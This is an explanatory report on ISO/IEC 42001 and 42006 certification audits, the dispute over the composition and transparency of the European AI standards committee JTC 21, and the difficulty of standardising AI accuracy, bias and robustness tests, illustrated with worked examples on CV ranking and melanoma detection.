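| Subject | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | What ISO/IEC 42006 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to clients | A certification body may not offer consultancy on management systems or do its clients' internal audits | The ban extends to advice on managing AI, information security, data protection and risk, and calling an internal audit an "inspection" does not get round it |
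| Auditors | The body sets its own competence criteria | Minimum education, work experience, training and audit practice |
| Outsourcing | The body may outsource audits, but not to a consultancy | No outsourcing, although the body can contract individual auditors |
| Audit time | The body needs a documented procedure for working it out | A set method of calculation |
| Secret material | The body must keep it confidential | The client declares beforehand what it will withhold, such as source code, and the audit cannot start if too little remains to examine |
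| Liability | The body needs adequate cover | Cover must be in proportion to the client's turnover |
| Certificate | Scope, dates and the standard used | The version of the statement of applicability, and a sentence that the certificate does not authorise labelling of products |

Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training and four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. Each auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training, and either ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, bias, data quality and impact assessment, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

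One year of AI-related work is a low requirement for someone who has to judge whether a developer's method of testing for bias makes sense. The requirement for team leaders is even lower for now. They are supposed to have taken part in three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but until the end of 2027, three information-security audits are enough. The rule is understandable, since hardly anyone could have had the right experience in 2025, but in the meantime a customer cannot assume that the person leading an AI audit has done one before.

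The annex to ISO's final draft bases audit time on the number of people involved in the life cycle of the AI systems. The certification body converts that number into auditor days and then adjusts the result. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* explains that people who divide their time count by their hours on AI. A company with ten engineers working full-time on AI and eight lawyers and support staff who each spend a quarter of their time on it would count twelve people. The body may not cut the total after calculating it, which makes it harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter audits.

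Headcount is an awkward starting point for AI, however, because twelve people can run software that ranks a million applicants. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body must also consider the complexity of the client and the risks of its products, which may lengthen the audit, but the initial figure is still based on how many people work on the software rather than how many it affects.

### How a certification audit runs

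The company applies to a certification body and must disclose who has advised it on its management system. It may first pay for a readiness assessment to find gaps. If the certification body does this assessment, it may examine only the scope of the audit and the company's readiness for it, and may not recommend solutions. The body then plans a three-year programme. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) gives typical timings from Schellman, an American certification body.

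In stage 1, which usually takes one or two days, the auditors read the company's documents. They check the scope, policies, methods for assessing risk and impact, and statement of applicability, and warn the company about anything that could become a nonconformity. The company normally has four to twelve weeks to fix these problems. If more than six months pass, the auditors may have to repeat stage 1.

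Stage 2 takes from three days to nine or more. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. They must also establish whether the system is effective and has achieved its objectives. They do not check whether the company obeys the law in general. NABCB's checklist includes a note that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

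Auditors work from samples, and the rules call for "appropriate" sampling without fixing a number. Suppose the company has 400 records of model tests, of which 20 have a serious fault, and the auditors read 20 at random. They will miss every faulty record about 35% of the time. The audit team must tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling leaves some uncertainty, and the written report must include a disclaimer saying so.

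The auditors grade each nonconformity as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose. The auditors are not allowed to suggest a cause or remedy, because that would be consulting, and they would later have to judge their own advice. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, except in the year of recertification, and the first of these must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. Tamura estimates that each visit takes two to five days or more, about a third of the time of the first audit. The auditors look at only part of the system, but they always check complaints, internal audits, changes and the company's response to earlier findings. The certification body can also visit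 at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint.

A recertification audit covers the whole system again before the certificate expires. If a major nonconformity is still open on the expiry date, the certificate lapses. The certification body can restore it within six months if the company completes the remaining work. After six months, the certification body must repeat at least stage 2.

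### One nonconformity, from evidence to closure

Suppose the CV company's own procedure requires an impact assessment before every new version of its ranking model goes live. The company released fourteen versions last year. During stage 2, an auditor picks five and asks for their assessments, but the company can produce only three. The product manager explains that engineers marked the other two releases "urgent", which lets them skip the step.

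The auditor writes a finding against clause 8, which requires the company to carry out its impact assessments. The finding lists the two releases, their dates, the missing records and the sentence in the company's procedure. The auditor discusses the evidence with the company to make sure it is accurate. One forgotten assessment would probably count as minor, but the team grades this finding as major because anybody can bypass the check by choosing a label.

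The company first assesses the two versions. It also checks the nine releases the auditor did not pick and finds another without an assessment. It then looks for the cause and learns that engineers used the "urgent" label because the assessment took eight days and customers were waiting for repairs. The company writes a shorter assessment for small changes and alters its release software so that no version can go live without an assessment.

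The certification body reviews the explanation. Two months later, an auditor verifies that the remedy works by examining four new releases, including two urgent ones, and finds an assessment for each. The auditor closes the finding, and the decision-maker grants the certificate. If the certification body had been unable to verify the remedy within six months of the last day of stage 2, it would have had to repeat stage 2. If the nonconformity had been minor, it would only have needed to accept the company's plan before granting the certificate. The auditors check both major and minor nonconformities again on their first surveillance visit.

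The auditors in this example confirmed that the company now assesses every release, and they could ask whether its assessment method was sensible. They did this without ever running the ranking model.

### Who holds certificates, and for what

Worldwide figures for ISO/IEC 42001 certification lag behind the market. ISO's annual survey counts valid certificates for its main management-system standards, but the 16 standards in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) do not include ISO/IEC 42001. For comparison, the survey counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001. The next edition covers accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). So far, accreditation news and individual certificates are better evidence of ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

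The market for ISO/IEC 42001 certification appears to be young. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that only four certification bodies had accreditation for the standard from the joint accreditation system of Australia and New Zealand by September 2026. Snode, a South African cybersecurity company that passed its audit in July 2026, described itself as among the first in the country. BSI reports that 26% of the business leaders it surveyed said their organisations were taking steps to align with the standard. A company can align with it without being audited, so that figure measures interest rather than the number of certificates.

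Some large AI developers obtained certification early. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, followed in January 2025, and its certificate appears in a public register (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025). IBM, which links its certificate to its Granite models, completed the process in less than three months, and the auditors recorded no nonconformities. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, is also certified.

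A list of certificate holders gives little idea of what the auditors examined at each company. AWS's 2024 certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer of any other AWS service would have had to ask whether the audit included it.

The certificate of the Danish software company Auditdata (2026) has a different kind of scope. It covers the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", as well as in consulting and internal processes. It refers to version 2 of the company's statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026. The on-site audit ended on 2 April, the decision followed a week later, and the first surveillance visit is due by 9 April 2027. The certificate includes the required sentence about labelling but names no model or product. A hospital that buys Auditdata's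 software can learn from the certificate that an auditor examined how the company manages its own use of AI, but would have to ask for the statement of applicability to find out which controls that involved.

### A certificate for the company, not the model

The main objection to relying on such audits is that a management system can be sound while the model behaves badly. The standard also lets the company decide what is good enough. It defines data quality as whether data meet "the organization's data requirements for a specific context", and the company sets its own AI objectives. One CV company might tolerate a gap of two percentage points between the error rates for men and women, and a competitor might tolerate ten. Both could pass if each had assessed the risk, justified its limit and kept to it.

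Companies don't always make this clear when they advertise. IBM says its certificate validates that Granite "aligns with internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI". ServiceNow writes of "certified AI services", although a footnote on the same page limits the certificate to the management system. The rules for certification bodies forbid clients to imply that a management-system certificate covers a product or service. Outsiders also have difficulty checking such claims. A certification body must confirm a certificate's status and scope on request, but it keeps the audit report confidential unless the client agrees to release it. AWS and IBM chose to announce that their auditors had found nothing wrong, but a company whose auditors found problems could keep them private.

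Defenders reply that a test result doesn't show whether the developer will test the next version as carefully, which an audit examines. Auditors also look beyond paperwork to check whether the company's monitoring leads to action, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to be able to trace evidence of harm to its source. A rejected applicant who suspects bias can complain to the certification body, which must then consider whether the company's management system is effective. This argument is persuasive for companies that set themselves demanding limits but weaker for those with lax limits, because auditors will mostly hold a company to its own rules. Only evidence from practice can show whether certified companies have fewer failures.

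Defenders also point out that management-system audits and product assessments can be used together. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 that a product certification scheme can use the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as one component, "to avoid double tests". The product certifier would accept the audit of the company's routines and spend its own time on the software. BSI is seeking designation as a notified body under the AI Act so it can sell both assessments together.

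Combining the management-system audit with product assessments would answer the objection, but would lose some of the simplicity that made the single audit attractive. The company with six products would still need six product assessments, and possibly different ones in different markets. The certificate also has no special legal effect in Europe. CEN and CENELEC have adopted the text as EN ISO/IEC 42001, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from Estonia's standards body, EVS, but the Commission rejected it as a basis for Article 17.

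## The case against leaving questions of rights to standards committees

Some critics argue that how much bias or error people must accept is a political question for legislators and courts. They object both to letting companies set their own limits, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and to having JTC 21 set them. They say private committees have no mandate to decide the question and lack the necessary openness and balance.

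Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, makes the most detailed version of this criticism in *Bias baked in* (2025). *Bias baked in* draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards, including trade-union and consumer representatives who work inside the committees they criticise.

### Why a limit on bias is a political choice

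Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply for jobs for which they are all qualified. The CV-ranking software wrongly rejects 10% of the men and 14% of the women, or 112 people in total. Its engineers can retune it to wrongly reject 13% of each group, which closes the gap but raises the total to 130. The engineers can calculate both results, but they cannot determine by measurement whether equal treatment of men and women is worth 18 more wrongful rejections.

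Safety standards also involve judgement, such as how much load a lift cable must hold. But a stronger cable protects everyone in the lift, whereas a limit on bias can move errors from one group of people to another. The AI Act leaves many such decisions open. Article 9, for example, requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has criticised the Act's requirements for this kind of ambiguity.

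Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that companies had never before used harmonised standards to show that they respect fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in standards work, accepts that standards are useful for technical details, because including them all in a law would make it even more complex. But she objects to handing decisions about rights to private organisations with a financial interest in the outcome.

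A committee can avoid the political choice by prescribing steps without specifying the required result. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, gave the example of a standard that lists steps for finding and reducing bias in a dataset. A company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates. The company would then have in effect decided for itself how much bias is acceptable, and a presumption of conformity may protect that decision.

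A dispute over the word "risk" shows how a definition can affect people's rights. ISO and IEC standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. According to an unnamed expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21, this definition would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against their own opportunities and profits. The expert said nobody challenged it in SC 42 until JTC 21 considered using it to support a law. The European Commission agreed in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

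Critics can fairly say that a definition with political consequences had been treated as a technical one. But European experts noticed the problem, and the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of it.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or employers without prior consent, unless the official minutes contain that information. Outsiders therefore have only two counts of the committee's membership, and these appear to conflict.

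| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's own questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025, with internal results in August |
| People counted | 143 people whom researchers linked to the committee, mostly through LinkedIn | Committee experts who answered |
| Result | 55% from companies and consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia and "independents" combined |
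| Publication | Totals and method | Full results only on an internal platform |

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other users described as members, along with a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, 13 from civil society and 29 (20% of the total) in other categories. It could not confirm every person's membership, but several insiders said the list looked accurate.

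The list was certainly incomplete. In January 2025 the European Commission counted more than 200 registered experts, and ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, put the number above 300 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions their membership online. That seems too confident, because consultants can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants gain little from it.

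JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC chairs, ran the questionnaire. It asked about members' origin, gender, skills, the interests they represent and the time they spend on the work, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter promised a synthesis in its next edition, but the November edition did not include one. The European Commission later gave the Ombudsman the "more than half" result without saying how many experts had replied or how large each group was. People who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to reply, which would understate industry's share of the experts.

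The two counts also use different categories. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with companies because consultants do not have to disclose their clients, whereas a self-employed consultant could presumably have chosen "independent" in the questionnaire. This difference could reverse the result. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people came from neither companies nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, and the 29 unclassified people all belonged to public bodies or similar organisations, the non-industry side would have had 72 members, a bare majority.

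The Commission's statements do not resolve the matter. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and said it had access to the full list of members. In August it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, and later explained that the list names only the national body that appointed each person. Its January statement may therefore not have been based on a count. The committee's membership may also have changed by the time of the questionnaire.

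On this evidence, industry is clearly the largest single interest in JTC 21, but it may or may not have a majority. Civil society in the narrow sense is probably a small minority. The questionnaire's figure of "more than half" is consistent with this, because it also includes academics, officials and independents.

### Who does the work and who votes

Large companies can make more use of a committee seat than trade unions or non-profits can. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow its work and at most five write the standards. A large company can pay an employee to help write them. A trade-union expert may have to cover several working groups at once, and one non-profit participant waited nine months for access to the documents.

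Multinationals can also join the national standards body of every country where they have a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described seeing an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another when both worked for the same company. Another expert recalled people from seven countries making very similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. Participants hear only a speaker's name and country at these meetings, so an outsider may not notice that several speakers share an employer.

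The national bodies vote on drafts, so the membership of their mirror committees matters at least as much as the membership of JTC 21. Only a few of them publish their membership lists. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on France's AI committee and civil society held 4%. In Britain, whose standards body is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, two of the committee's 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. These figures are better evidence than the LinkedIn count because they come from the national bodies' own lists, although three countries are too few to represent more than 30.

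Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to the same investigation. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national committee agreed, but someone with the time to lead a delegation also has more opportunity to shape that position beforehand. Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted JTC 21's plenary meeting in Dublin in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that national bodies take turns to organise the meetings and choose the venue, and that a university had hosted the meeting after Dublin.

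Large companies can also influence European standards through international ones. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory identified an editor for seven of those texts, and six of the editors worked for companies. Consumer and trade-union bodies with a guaranteed place in European standards work have no such guarantee at ISO and IEC, and would need more staff to take part in both. ITU also describes participation in AI standards work as skewed, with civil society and small firms among the underrepresented groups.

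None of this proves that companies have weakened a particular clause. Several interviewees believed they had, and one blamed lobbying for how often ISO and IEC texts contain recommendations instead of requirements. But most of the interviewees were anonymous, and the confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from checking their accounts against the minutes.

### The replies from the Commission and the committee

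The European Commission's main reply is that the work needs industry's knowledge. Writing a test that a laboratory can repeat requires knowing how engineers test models. Companies will also be the main users of the standards, so the Commission considers it reasonable for them to take a central part. These are good reasons to include many engineers on the committees, but weaker reasons to let them decide what error rate a rejected applicant must accept, because knowing how to measure error gives no one special authority over how much of it is fair.

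Defenders also point out that anyone can apply to join a national body and can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, ran until 22 January 2026. Before that, the committee's own members had sent in more than 1,100 comments on an earlier draft, and they sent more than 1,300 on the draft risk management standard, according to ETUC. Members seem to have argued seriously over the texts, but the totals do not show whose comments led to changes. The public enquiry also comes only after the experts have settled the structure and most of the definitions.

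EU law gives four organisations a right to take part in standards-setting on behalf of groups that industry might otherwise outvote. They can join the discussions but cannot vote. People in the field call them "Annex III organisations", after the annex to Regulation 1025/2012 that sets their criteria. The European Commission told the Ombudsman what they do in JTC 21 and how much it pays them in an average year for all their standards work, including AI.

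| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
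| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year and, according to the Commission's own evaluation, cover most of what the organisations spend on this work. But SBS, which receives the largest grant and leads the most important working group, represents businesses. Small firms often disagree with Microsoft, but they may have just as much reason to want a cheap test for bias. ETUC, which represents the people whose CVs the software ranks, receives the least. Other organisations that work on children's rights, equality and algorithms, such as 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, also take part. The Commission says rights experts are far more numerous in JTC 21 than in committees for other product laws, and the critics do not dispute this.

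Some evidence suggests that the consumer representatives have had an effect. CEN-CENELEC credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the start and pressing for clear requirements. ANEC has also published a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights. Yet the enquiry draft still left consultation of the people affected optional. Dornier said before the votes that participation had improved, but only the results would show whether it had made a difference.

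Access is harder in the national standards bodies, which hold the votes. The European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) reports that eight of the 14 member states that answered the question had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups and academics take part in standards work. The Commission's later evaluation reported that the four EU-funded organisations think patchy participation in the national bodies reduces their influence in Europe.

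The last reply is that the Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and that member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. This gives public authorities a veto, which partly answers the complaint about mandate. But checking a standard against the Act does little where the Act says only "acceptable" or "appropriate", which is where critics expect a committee to make political choices.

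### James Elliott: standards as part of EU law

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the critics' position. In the earlier case, a building in Dublin cracked after the crushed stone beneath it swelled, and the builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the stone's supplier. The Irish courts had to interpret a European standard for such stone, and asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret the standard itself.

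In October 2016 the Court ruled that it did, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. A private organisation writes the text, but the Commission requests it, supervises the work through what the Court called "detailed monitoring", and gives the result legal effect by citing it.

The ruling made it harder for the European Commission to disclaim responsibility for the standards bodies' work. In January 2025, officials told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was "not responsible" for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how. The Ombudsman found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's case law. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete, and accepted that it must monitor the process and check the result. It also listed changes it had made since the ruling, including new guidance for officials and a new template for its requests.

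### Public.Resource.Org: free access to the text

If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it, but standards bodies hold copyright in their texts and most sell copies. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies.

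In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. EU rules on access to documents let it withhold a text that has commercial value, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest here because the rule of law requires free access to EU law, and these standards are part of it. The Court did not abolish the copyright. ISO and IEC, whose texts CEN and CENELEC often adopt, sued the Commission in the EU's General Court in late 2024 over how it applied the judgment to standards that contain their material.

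The European Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its view, the duty to disclose begins only when a standard is cited and gains legal effect, and does not extend to drafts, experts' contributions, agendas or minutes. The Commission says it must refuse requests for this material because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

On this reading, the Commission has had to provide EN 18286 on request since October. A rejected applicant could ask for a copy to see how the CV company is supposed to manage quality, but could not demand the draft standard on bias, which matters more to the case but is not yet law. The duty also doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission has not cited it for the Act.

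The narrow reading follows the Court's reasoning, which depended on legal effect. Under this reading, the public gains a right to the text only after the last chance to change it has passed. The public enquiry gives earlier access to one version of a draft, but people who were not in the meetings cannot find out which alternatives the committee rejected or who opposed them.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

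Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her letter to the Commission's president, published as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, accepted the critics' starting point. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make both technical and "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems. She asked the Commission thirteen questions and asked to inspect its documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their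 employers.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 and rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that if JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that sell AI could not take part, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a sound objection to copying the expert-group rules in full, but not to publishing affiliations or making consultants name their clients, since neither would exclude anybody. On publication, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

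By April the European Ombudsman was satisfied with much of what she had learned about monitoring and inclusiveness, but not with what she had learned about transparency. Her *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court of Justice had required access to finished standards but had not ruled on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to establish whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

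The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjected their work to "meaningful substantive review" and was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

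The Commission can say that an independent investigator found nothing improper in its conduct, and Corporate Europe Observatory can say that the same investigator thought the process should be more open. But the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so her finding concerns only how the Commission supervised them. She did not rule that JTC 21 is balanced, or that it is the right place to decide how much bias the law should tolerate. Her suggestions are also not binding.

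### What would settle the dispute

CEN and CENELEC could settle the argument about balance fairly quickly, without naming anybody, by publishing the 2025 questionnaire with the number of replies, the size of each group and a definition of "independent". The questionnaire also asked how much time members spend on the work, so the results might show whether people from industry do most of it.

Finding out whether the balance of members affects the standards would take longer. A researcher with access to comments on draft standards could record who proposed each change to a requirement on bias, accuracy or human oversight, and which changes the committee accepted. If companies' proposals to weaken requirements succeeded much more often than civil society's proposals to strengthen them, the critics would have the evidence of influence they now lack. If the two sides did about equally well, the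 number of seats would matter less than the critics suppose.

The finished standards will also show whether the committee made any political choices. If the standard on bias sets a maximum difference between groups, a private committee will have made a decision that critics think belongs to legislators. If it only defines how to measure the difference and requires the provider to publish the result, the committee will have mostly kept to technical work. A standard that lets each provider choose both the measure and the limit would confirm Shrishak's warning about ticking boxes.

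A perfectly balanced committee would still be unelected, so adding more trade unionists will not satisfy people who object to it on that ground. Legislators or regulators could instead set the limits themselves for each use and leave the methods of measurement to the committees. Public officials would then make the choice between 112 and 130 wrongful rejections. This would be slow, however, and legislators chose not to include such limits in the AI Act.

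In October, Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission had proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. The Commission had announced the revision as a way to make standard-setting faster and easier to join, particularly for small firms and start-ups. The Parliament and the Council could now amend the proposal to require CEN and CENELEC to publish affiliations, clients and minutes, whether or not the Commission acts on the Ombudsman's suggestions.

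## The case that AI testing is too immature to standardise

Some researchers doubt that anybody yet knows how to test an AI system, which even a perfectly balanced committee would need to know to write a standard. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but engineers have no agreed way to measure much of this. These researchers think a committee writing a standard now must either stay vague and let companies choose their own tests, or prescribe one test for everybody that may be poor and could stay in force for years.

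Standards bodies concede part of this argument. In an overview of robustness testing for neural networks, the type of software behind most modern AI, ISO/IEC (2021) called the subject "an open area of research".

### What the test standards contain

An auditor checking an AI product, rather than the company's management system, can already consult ISO/IEC documents on classification performance, data quality, bias and robustness. These documents cover what to measure, how to calculate it and what to record, but none sets a pass mark for a particular use, such as the share of melanomas that skin-cancer software must find.

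ISO/IEC TS 4213 is the closest to pure measurement. It covers classifiers, which sort cases into groups such as "melanoma" and "harmless". ISO/IEC (2022) divides the work into five steps: decide on the task, specify the measures, run the test, collect the outputs and report the results. It gives a formula for each measure, so two laboratories that count the same errors will calculate the same accuracy. Users choose which measures to apply. In May 2026 ISO/IEC registered a draft of a full standard to replace this technical specification. The new standard will also cover recommendations, numerical predictions and the grouping of similar cases.

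The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality gives companies more freedom. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it defines data as good if they meet the company's own requirements. An auditor can count how many CVs in a training set lack an employment date, but the company decides how many are acceptable.

The final draft of ISO/IEC TS 12791, on bias (ISO/IEC, 2024), requires a company to define its tolerances for error before it evaluates the system and to justify them in writing, but it does not suggest any values. If the system works better for some groups than for others, the company must tell the people concerned and explain the difference. Any limits on the system's outputs must be numerical, such as a maximum rate of wrongful rejections. But the draft also states that quantitative assessment of unwanted bias is "not usually tractable", so limits on error rates will catch only part of the problem.

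CEN and CENELEC have also adopted the document, although the article *Standardised bias?* points out that it is a technical specification, not a full standard. Their own planned standard, *prEN 18283*, may leave companies similar freedom. It covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which gives the company a large say in what counts as bias. New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring software likewise specify how to measure bias but set no limit on it.

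### One robustness test, step by step

Robustness means that a system keeps performing well when conditions change. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers it in three parts. Part 1, from 2021, is a technical report that gives an overview and sets no requirements.

Part 2 explains how to prove mathematically that a network will behave in a certain way. In an example from ISO/IEC (2023), a network recognises a car in a picture, and the tester tries to prove that it will still do so if the picture is rotated by up to five degrees. The attempt can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A proof is strong evidence, but it covers only that picture.

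Part 3, which covers statistical testing, is still a draft. Voting on it closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Under the draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), a company selling software that looks for melanomas in phone photographs would first describe the conditions of use, such as adults photographing their own skin. It would then list the disturbances the software should withstand, such as blur and poor light. Before the assessment, it would set a threshold for each disturbance and justify it in writing.

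Next, the company compares the results with and without the disturbance. If the software finds 90% of melanomas in sharp photographs and 78% in blurred ones, its performance has dropped by 12 percentage points. Under the draft, the software is robust if the company set its threshold at 15 points, but not if it chose 10. The company must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as blur in poor light, and repeat the assessment while the software is in use.

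The draft also describes a more direct test. The company could slightly blur 1,000 photographs and count how many of the software's answers change. If 30 change, the failure rate is 3%, which the company again compares with its own threshold.

An auditor can check that the company set the threshold in advance and gave reasons for it, which prevents the company from quietly moving the threshold after a bad result. But a company may instead choose the threshold during development, after measuring the software's normal performance, and so pick one it expects to meet. Measuring the drop in performance can also favour weak software. A rival product that finds 60% of melanomas in sharp photographs and 58% in blurred ones drops only two percentage points, so it counts as more robust than the product that finds 78% in blurred photographs.

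### A screening tool that passes or fails depending on the measure

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) analyses what the Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" would require of a developer in practice, and identifies four choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to test on and where to set the pass mark. Its running example is melanoma detection, starting with an app advertised as having "99.8% accuracy". Because melanoma is so rare, software that never detected it could achieve a similar figure across the whole population.

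An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Of 10,000 people who photograph a mole, 50 have melanoma. The software scores each photograph and flags those above a cut-off that the company chooses. A useless rival product never flags anybody.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 defines the three measures needed to compare them. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Recall is the share of melanomas that the software finds. Precision is the share of flagged people who have melanoma.

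| | Useless product | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 10 | 455 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.4% |
| Recall | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Precision | Undefined | 67% | 9% |

If the pass mark is 99% accuracy, the useless product passes, and so does the version with the high cut-off, which misses 30 of the 50 melanomas. The version with the low cut-off, which finds 45, fails. Only the low cut-off version passes if the mark is 85% recall, and only the high cut-off version passes if it is 50% precision.

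Combining precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, doesn't remove the problem. The high cut-off, which misses most of the cancers, scores 0.50, while the low one scores 0.16. ISO/IEC warns that accuracy alone can mislead when one group is much larger than the other, and offers alternatives, but the company still has to choose among them.

Choosing a cut-off well requires comparing the harms. The low cut-off finds 25 more melanomas but raises 445 more false alarms, so it is the better setting if missing a melanoma is at least 18 times as bad as sending a healthy person to a dermatologist. Most people would probably put the figure much higher. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even using such a factor is ethically controversial, because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

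Precision also depends on the test data. Suppose the company tests the version with the low cut-off at a specialist clinic, where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have melanoma. If the software recognises the disease equally well there, it will find 900 cases and raise about 410 false alarms. The same software will then have a precision of 69% instead of 9%.

Results also vary by chance. A result of 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If the pass mark were 85%, a second laboratory that tested another 10,000 people could easily find 42 out of 50, or 84%, and fail software that the first laboratory had passed. A standard would have to state whether the whole range must be above the pass mark or only the best estimate.

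The pass mark depends on what the software is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but that a lower level of performance might be enough for software that supplements visits to a general practitioner. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for all high-risk systems, and expect the European standard on accuracy to focus on procedure. That prediction cannot be checked yet, because JTC 21's work on a separate accuracy standard began only on 4 August 2026. The date comes from DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, which gives the same date for robustness.

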